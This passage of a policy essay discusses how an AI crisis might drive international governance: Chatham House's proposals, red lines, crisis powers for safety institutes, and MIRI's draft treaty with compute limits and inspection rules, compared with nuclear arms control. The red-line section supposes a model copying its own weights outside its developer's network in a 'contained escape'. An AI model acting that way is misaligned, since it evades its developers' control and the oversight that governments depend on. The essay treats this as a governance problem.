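Writing for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues take the more hopeful view that an AI crisis could lead to rapid and binding international change if governments, companies and international bodies have prepared for it. They think infrastructure and economic crises that hurt all the major powers equally offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance. They also expect AI crises to spread, for instance from a cyberattack to a market panic, which would make it harder for any government to treat the damage as somebody else's problem.

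They draw a different lesson from WannaCry, that states may find it easier to coordinate on narrow technical crises than on broad disruption because officials defer to specialists. Both lessons can hold if a broad crisis creates the will for a treaty and a narrow one leads experts to cooperate in practice, but in that case neither kind of crisis leads to inspection of AI laboratories. Expert cooperation after a narrow crisis would probably stay on the lower rungs. The financial reforms after 2008 reached rung 4, but partly because the assessors saw no military secrets.

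The hopeful view is more plausible over decades. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, historians of the early nuclear age describe a few years after 1944 when leading figures seriously considered giving up national control of the bomb. Their proposals failed, but people who want strong international institutions for AI still cite them as proof that governments can discuss such ideas. Likewise, an AI crisis that produced only a notification duty might make inspection a respectable subject when the next crisis comes, though states may not have decades to wait with AI.

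### What governments could prepare

Chatham House wants states to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Its example is the Montreal Protocol's 2016 Kigali Amendment, which reduces the use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before enough governments were willing to adopt one, so states could act quickly once they were willing. A similar AI text would need a settled core of obligations, separate modules that negotiators could match to the crisis, and existing enforcement bodies.

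Questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty decide how high on the ladder a treaty reaches. Drafting would be much easier if the drafters postponed them until states were ready to approve the text, but the resulting draft could be adopted within weeks and still leave inspection until the alarm had faded. Drafting a mild and a strict version of the inspection chapter would be more useful, because ministers would then have specific options to choose between while they were still frightened.

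Red lines, or limits that everyone agrees in advance not to cross, could do more than a draft treaty. The Future Society (2026), an AI policy organisation, reports on closed discussions in Athens in which experts looked for diplomatic routes to thresholds that governments could measure and enforce. Suppose that states had agreed that no model may copy its weights outside its developer's network, and that any such event must be reported within 48 hours. A contained escape at one laboratory would then be a breach of a rule rather than an odd technical story. It could have some of the effect of discovering a hidden system, even if nobody died. The red lines would probably be voluntary at first, but breaking them would still give other governments a reason to ask for more.

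Chatham House also proposes giving national AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis and placing their staff closer to political leaders. Governments would define in advance when officials could demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system, and courts and parliaments would watch for abuse. The institutes could form cross-border rapid-response teams, starting among allies that already share intelligence.

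This would help with the shortage of trained inspectors, which a crisis cannot fix quickly, but China would have little reason to trust teams made up of America's allies. Chatham House also recommends diplomatic back-channels, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. These could stop an accident from looking like an attack, though they would not solve the problem of China's distrust. Joint investigations could help in the same way. In December 2024 Britain and the European Union jointly attributed a cyber threat to Russia, and a finding about an AI disaster would carry more weight if China and a neutral country such as Singapore or Switzerland had taken part.

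Other preparations are mainly technical. Developers could build in circuit breakers, which automatically block certain dangerous outputs, and switches that shut a system down. Chips that report their location and activity could let outsiders verify some facts without entering a building. Of all the preparations, these have the best chance of moving states from rung 2 to rung 4, because they could reduce what a government gives up by accepting checks. Most don't yet exist at scale.

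### A ready text for the top rungs

The most detailed draft treaty for the upper rungs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out an agreement led by the United States and China, with commentary on each article.

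The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Below 10²² operations, anyone can train a model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and above 10²⁴ training is illegal apart from special exceptions. The upper limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded it. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so an exempt cluster would be too small to train a large model.

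| Provision | How it works | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of chips | Inspectors have continuing physical access to declared facilities | 4 |
| Challenge inspections | The inspected state must open a suspect site within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year | 5 |
| Approval of training | Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before a large run starts | 6 |
| Pause orders | A technical body can halt a run that shows worrying abilities | 6 |
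| Penalties | The council can call for sanctions or make a state give up AI hardware | 6 |

The approval rule would be a bigger concession than anything the superpowers have accepted in other fields. A Chinese inspector could block an American company's training run by refusing to sign. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and says that states may need to act pre-emptively in self-defence against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

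Challenge inspections under the MIRI draft need the agreement of every member of an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single council member a veto. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this with permanent monitoring and by allowing each power to rely on its own intelligence, but the veto would still cover the case that worries each country most, a secret site in the other.

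Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak sensitive information, and the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI. They say that the political will does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages. The treaty would then grow out of weaker versions, as the nuclear inspection systems did.

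An agreement drafted before a crisis can become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that once needed 27 times as many, so a limit that was safe when diplomats wrote it might no longer be safe when a disaster led states to adopt it. The draft lets its technical body change the limits quickly, subject to a veto by either power.

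States would also want the right to withdraw. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the first START treaty as perhaps the closest existing model. That treaty had a 15-year term and allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". Such a clause makes signing easier, but six months is a long time in AI development, and a state that left would keep everything it had learned about its rival's laboratories.

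The draft is unrealistic as a treaty that states might sign in the weeks after a disaster, because it asks the two leading powers to accept nearly every intrusion on their sovereignty at once. It is more useful as a source of worked-out clauses. Negotiators who wanted only chip monitoring, for example, could use just those clauses.

### Limits of the nuclear analogy

The MIRI draft borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and much of the expectation that a disaster will bring inspectors comes from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history, and many of them point out that the two technologies differ in ways that directly affect inspection. Nuclear material is physical, while an AI model is software that its owner can copy and move. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start,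 and AI changes faster than international institutions do. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules even for nuclear technology.

Critics of the analogy also argue that governments shared an understanding of the nuclear danger after Hiroshima but have no such agreement about AI. An AI disaster could bring them closer to one. But the lesson they drew would depend on whether it was a blackout, a crash or a pandemic, and none of these would show the danger of superintelligence as clearly as Hiroshima showed the danger of a war with many nuclear weapons.

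To get around the difficulty with software, some researchers in the review focus on chips, which are physical and come from a few suppliers. Hatz cites Baker's view that this could make verification about as hard as nuclear verification, which states have already managed. Unlike uranium, however, chips give off no radiation for instruments to detect. Even inspectors who counted every chip could not recall a model once someone had published its weights.

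The early nuclear years also suggest that alarm alone may not be enough to make states accept oversight. In 1946, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the danger plain, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled raw materials for bombs and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from others.

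An inspection treaty proposed by the country leading in AI would meet the same suspicion. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China equal votes to avoid this, but equal votes would also let either country block an inspection of itself.
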